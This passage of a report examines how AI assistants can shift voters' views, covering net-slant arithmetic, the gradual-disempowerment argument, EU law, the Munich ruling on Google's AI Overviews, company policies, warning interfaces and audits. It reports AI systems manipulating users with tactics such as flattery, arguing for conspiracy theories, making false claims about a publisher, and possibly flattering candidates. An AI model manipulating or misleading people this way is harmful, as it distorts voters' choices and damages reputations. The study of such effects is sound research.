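where reach is the share of voters who use an assistant and shift is the percentage of those users whose votes it changes. The table assumes that nobody uses both.

| Assistant favouring A | Assistant favouring B | Net shift to A | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of voters, shift of 2 points | None | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |
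| 50% of voters, shift of 2 points | 50% of voters, shift of 2 points | 0 | 0 |
| 50% of voters, shift of 2 points | 10% of voters, shift of 2 points | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 25% of voters, shift of 2 points | 50% of voters, shift of 1 point | 0 | 0 |

Opposing slants in AI assistants cancel completely only if the number of people reached, multiplied by the average shift in their views, is the same on both sides. There is no particular reason to expect this when one assistant has far more users than its rivals. A slant that all assistants share does not cancel at all. Even slants that cancel across a country can decide an election if one assistant is more popular in closely contested states.

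The 2016 example shows how important reach is. The outcome would have changed if about 39,000 voters in the three states had switched. At the rates Chen and colleagues measured, advertising a chatbot to all of the roughly 22 million adults there would have gained about 10,000 votes. An assistant that half the voters already used would have needed to change the votes of only 0.8% of its users.

### The result and how citizens reach it

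AI can harm the result of an election, how citizens make up their minds, or both. If two assistants mislead equal numbers of voters in opposite directions, the same candidate still wins, but many people have voted on a false impression. One slanted assistant can also mislead voters without changing the result if the election is a landslide. Changing the result is not always harmful. If an assistant corrects a false rumour about a candidate who then wins narrowly, it has changed the result by helping voters make a better-informed choice.

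Studies that find no effect on votes cannot rule out harm to the democratic process, and that harm can affect what happens after the election. A government learns less about what people want if slanted information has shaped their preferences, and voters who don't know what a policy did can't correct a mistake at the next election.

A chatbot gives its answers privately, so a candidate can't reply to a misleading claim that appeared in 10,000 separate conversations unless someone makes it public. Many voters once relied on a single party newspaper, but anyone could buy that newspaper, so opponents knew what it said and could answer it.

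### Culture and government without people

These arguments assume that rulers still need public support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could change. People influence governments deliberately, for example by voting, but governments also need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This gives even a dictator some reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and taxes on AI companies' profits funded the state, that reason would weaken even if elections continued.

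Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Until now, ideas have needed people to repeat them, and an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas themselves, so a harmful idea could survive without human followers.

A small example comes from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations and journalists wrote about them, and this text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could imitate it easily.

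In this account, people can lose influence without any machine or company planning it. Organisations replace people because AI is cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind. Voters could try to stop this, but companies that benefit could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. If citizens also learned about politics mainly through AI, they might not notice how much influence they were losing.

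The argument holds only if AI replaces people in most of their roles before they use their remaining power to protect themselves, and if a state that doesn't need its citizens' money will stop serving them. Oil states provide a partial test of the second condition. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions, and many other oil-rich states have never become democratic. This suggests that rights are more likely to last if people secure them before the state stops needing their taxes. But oil states still need many of their citizens to work, so they don't show what would happen if AI replaced that work too.

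Barnes worries that AI could make ideologies last longer. Ideologies now lose followers partly because parents and teachers pass them on imperfectly, and a personal AI tutor could pass on a belief much more faithfully. People who feared manipulation by their opponents' AI might also let only their own side's AI filter what they see. Society could then split into isolated groups, or an authoritarian government could become very hard to remove.

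She has serious doubts about this herself. Political canvassing has small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. She also thinks that most earlier fears about declining public knowledge were wrong. AI might be different mainly because people could spend so much time with it, and she compares its possible influence to that of a charismatic, opinionated spouse. In 2021 she estimated a 30% chance that developers could build such a trusted assistant at least a year before AI capable of long-term planning, but called her numbers "very made-up". She judged the overall danger to be perhaps a tenth of that from AI systems that pursue their own goals.

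Grokipedia fits part of her prediction, but ChatGPT has cited it to people who never chose to use it, so the two sides are not isolated from each other.

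## Laws, company policies and defences

A slanted AI assistant could damage shared knowledge while harming each user only slightly, but the law mostly deals with serious wrongs to individuals. Even the European Union's rules on AI, which are some of the most detailed, deal better with lies and grave harm than with a one-sided selection of true facts.

### What EU law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation by AI since February 2025. A system falls under the ban only if it meets four conditions:

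- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision;
- they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- that decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

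Suppose a European insurer's assistant summarizes a plan by listing its advantages first and putting "just" before its maximum yearly cost. A regulator could call this deceptive, because the European Commission's guidelines on the ban mention misleading as well as false information. But the regulator would also have to show that the wording changed customers' decisions and that those customers suffered significant harm. An effect on decisions is hard to show when the summary includes every important fact, and paying a few hundred euros too much probably wouldn't count as significant harm.

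An accurate but selective summary about politics is even less likely to fall under the ban. The Act's introduction describes significant harm mainly as damage to health or finances, and a voter who reads a one-sided account of a strike suffers neither. Harm to a group also counts, so a regulator could try to add up small effects on millions of people, but it would still have to prove what caused them.

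The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, which brings extra duties. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone those duties until December 2027. The duties would not apply to most assistants anyway, because general-purpose assistants are not intended to influence elections, even though they can influence voters.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That could cover a model that slants a minister's morning brief, even if every sentence in the brief is true. It would probably not cover a slant the model has by default, because that involves no strategy. Signing the code is voluntary.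 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, which includes manipulation, and Meta refused to sign.

Another law, the Digital Services Act, covers feeds and search results. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a ranking that doesn't use a profile of the user. They must assess risks to elections and public debate every year, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. These duties apply to Google Search, but it is less clear how a standalone chatbot fits the law's categories. The law also doesn't require rankings to be neutral, so a feed without profiling could still show everyone the same slanted selection.

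### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

People harmed by a false AI answer can use older laws. In January 2026, when people typed the name of a Munich publishing house into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". If they accepted, Google's AI Overview answered "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dishonest practices. It had confused the publisher and one of its subsidiaries with other firms. None of the linked pages connected them to those firms, and the first source listed, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

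The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to the address they had used, directed them to an online form, and three weeks later asked for more information. On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) granted a preliminary injunction against most of the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

German courts normally treat a search engine as an indirect contributor to any harm done by the pages it lists, so it has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The Munich court instead held Google directly liable, because the overview used its own words and structure and made claims that appeared in none of its sources. The usual reasons for leniency also did not apply, because Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it and people can use the internet well without overviews.

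Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a self-contained answer gives readers no reason to check it, and that the feature would lose much of its value if they had to. The court also noted that the publishers could not sue the linked sites, which had never made the accusations. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) adds that the court gave the overview weaker free-speech protection than a person's opinion, because an algorithm produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction.

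The ruling does not make Google liable for every mistake as soon as it appears. The court left open whether Google's duty to check begins only with a complaint, because the publishers in this case had complained. A Hamburg court had ruled more narrowly in September 2025 that Google must act only once the person affected has specifically shown that a statement is false, according to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026). It ordered Google to remove invented customer criticism of a company.

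Google said it would appeal against the Munich ruling and called the errors "specific and narrow" (The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). It then settled out of court, and neither side would discuss the terms, according to Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google*. Because of the settlement, no higher court reviewed the ruling.

Other German courts disagree about whose words an AI answer contains. On 1 June a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's trademark complaint, partly because users understand such overviews as summaries of other people's websites (Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026)). In September a court in Aachen followed Munich. Google's AI Mode had given a doctor another professor's criminal conviction, and Google had refused to act when he complained, as Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*,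 recounts. The Federal Court of Justice may settle the question, because a higher court in Hamm has allowed an appeal in a related case under unfair-competition law, according to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* notes that the facts in the Aachen case were real but belonged to a different man. The answer therefore made a false statement about the doctor, which he could sue over. If an assistant lists nine true points in a candidate's favour and omits a tenth that counts against her, it misleads voters, but probably none of them has a legal claim.

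*KI-Suche in der Kritik* reports that German states are considering a draft media treaty that would make AI services show how certain their answers on news and politics are. This could warn readers that a stated fact is uncertain, but not that an answer leaves facts out.

### What the AI companies promise

Company policies address selective truth more directly than the law does, but companies can change them at will. Companies have moved in different directions on whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. In 2026 the company published the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which measure this kind of influence on real people.

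OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks in April 2025. It said it would handle the problem through its rules for models, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Anthropic had no threshold for persuasion. In its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but described the capability as too poorly understood for firm commitments.

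The rules for how models should behave are stricter. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, and counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that ads would not influence the answers. That month Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which forbids it to create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Under the constitution, Claude should also give balanced information on political questions and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app likewise call for several viewpoints on contested topics.

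A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Claude Opus 4.6 came out shortly after the constitution, yet in the experiment by Costello and colleagues it argued persuasively for conspiracy theories when told to. This may be partly because developers also want models to write one-sided material on request, for example for debate practice. If a model has only its instructions, it may have no way to determine whether the person reading the argument asked for it.

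Anthropic also relaxed its customer rules on political content, which banned all campaign and lobbying content until September 2025. It now bans political uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters. An honest campaign can now write a leaflet with Claude, but Anthropic has to judge which campaigns are honest.

Two of the companies have published tests of political balance. In October 2025 OpenAI used about 500 questions on 100 topics and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers showed political bias. A month later Anthropic gave models paired requests from opposing political sides and rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97% and GPT-5 in 89%. The companies' results aren't comparable, because each chose its own definition and used its own model as the main judge. Neither test measured readers' opinions.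 Shu and colleagues found that even factually accurate summaries could shift opinions slightly.

### Warnings and flags

Developers can also change what users see, alongside instructions to be accurate and limits on reliance. The simplest such change is to add a warning. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants before a chat that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may emphasise one side of an issue. This alerts people to omission and framing without specifying what a particular model has left out.

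The two experiments involved 3,208 Americans. In the first, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, and in the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions. The model argued against the person's view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would argue made no significant further difference. Trust in AI in general did not fall significantly.

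A warning is easy to display, but it could make people discount good advice too. Suppose 90 of 100 users get accurate advice that moves them 8 points towards the truth, and the other 10 get slanted advice that moves them 8 points away from it. On average, users end up 6.4 points closer to the truth. A warning that halved both effects would reduce that gain to 3.2 points. Orchinik and Rand did not test honest advice, so nobody knows whether their warning would weaken its effect. People may also stop noticing a warning that appears before every chat.

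DISARM, an interface built by Smith and colleagues, gives more specific help. After the chatbot's third reply, it interrupts the user once with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it puts a small tag under any reply that contains a tactic such as flattery or false scarcity. Clicking the reply highlights the phrase and shows the tactic's name and the hidden aim it may serve. An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat, but test users found it overwhelming.

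The interface cut the average shift towards the chatbot's harmful aim from 15.3 points to 3.3, but people's confidence in their beliefs rose by about the same amount with or without it. The tags also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than their willingness to follow its advice, and users challenged its motives in fewer than one message in twenty.

The main weakness of DISARM is that its interface relied on the chatbot's own plan to label each reply. The researchers had made the chatbot choose its tactic before writing. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model scored just 0.01 to 0.11 against their labels. Even a good detector would miss omissions, because a missing fact leaves no phrase to highlight.

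### Sources, second opinions and choice of ranking

Visible sources work best against invented claims, since a reader can open the link and check. Checking takes time, and few people do it. Search Engine Journal cites a Pew study in which users clicked a link inside an AI summary on only 1% of the searches that showed a summary. Those who do click may find that the page doesn't support the answer. The Decoder reports an analysis by the AI company Oumi in which Google's overviews were correct 91% of the time, but the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct answers.

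A list of sources also can't reveal omissions if it includes only the pages the assistant used. A service could reduce this problem by listing relevant pages it found but left out, though this would make the answer longer and messier.

A second, independent system is a better check on omission, ordering and framing. In the earlier example of ten reports on a medicine, five were favourable and five were not. If one assistant shows three reports, all favourable, and a second picks three at random, the reader will see some contrary evidence 11 times out of 12, because the chance that the second picks only favourable ones is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or 1 in 12. This works only if the two assistants don't draw on the same pages. Asking twice also doubles the work, so it makes most sense for decisions that matter or are hard to reverse.

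Letting users choose how a service ranks items addresses ordering and, to some extent, tailoring. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a ranking option that doesn't use profiling. However, the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X suggest that switching to a chronological feed does little by itself to change political views, perhaps because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm introduced them to. Many users never change the default, and some would choose a ranking that favours their own side.

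### Outside audits

An individual can't see what an assistant tells other people, so only outsiders who collect many answers can detect tailoring or a slant across a whole population. In July 2026 AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, sent Google almost 4,500 searches about three German state elections through an interface Google provides for researchers under the Digital Services Act.

*Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* describes patterns in the results that no single user could have noticed. Questions about opinion polls never produced an AI Overview, while questions about parties and candidates did so 40% to 50% of the time. Searches about Saxony-Anhalt produced far fewer overviews than those about the other two states. Nearly half of the links led to fewer than ten sources, and an unusually large share went to YouTube, which Google owns.

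The overviews often described candidates' positions in positive terms. AlgorithmWatch suggests sycophancy as a possible cause, but party websites were among the ten most cited sources, so the overviews may have copied the parties' language. AlgorithmWatch could not determine which explanation was right, or why Google treated the states differently, because it saw only the results and not the instructions or filters behind them. Google replied only in general terms that its AI search features are neutral and draw on diverse sources.

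Audits also depend on the owner's cooperation. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access to public data that the law requires. A company could also give researchers different answers than it gives customers, so auditors should compare some of their results with what volunteers see in their own browsers.

Auditors need large samples to detect small slants. If an assistant described one party favourably in 50% of answers and its rival in 55%, an auditor would need about 1,560 independent answers on each party to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would have to start again whenever the company changed the model or its instructions.
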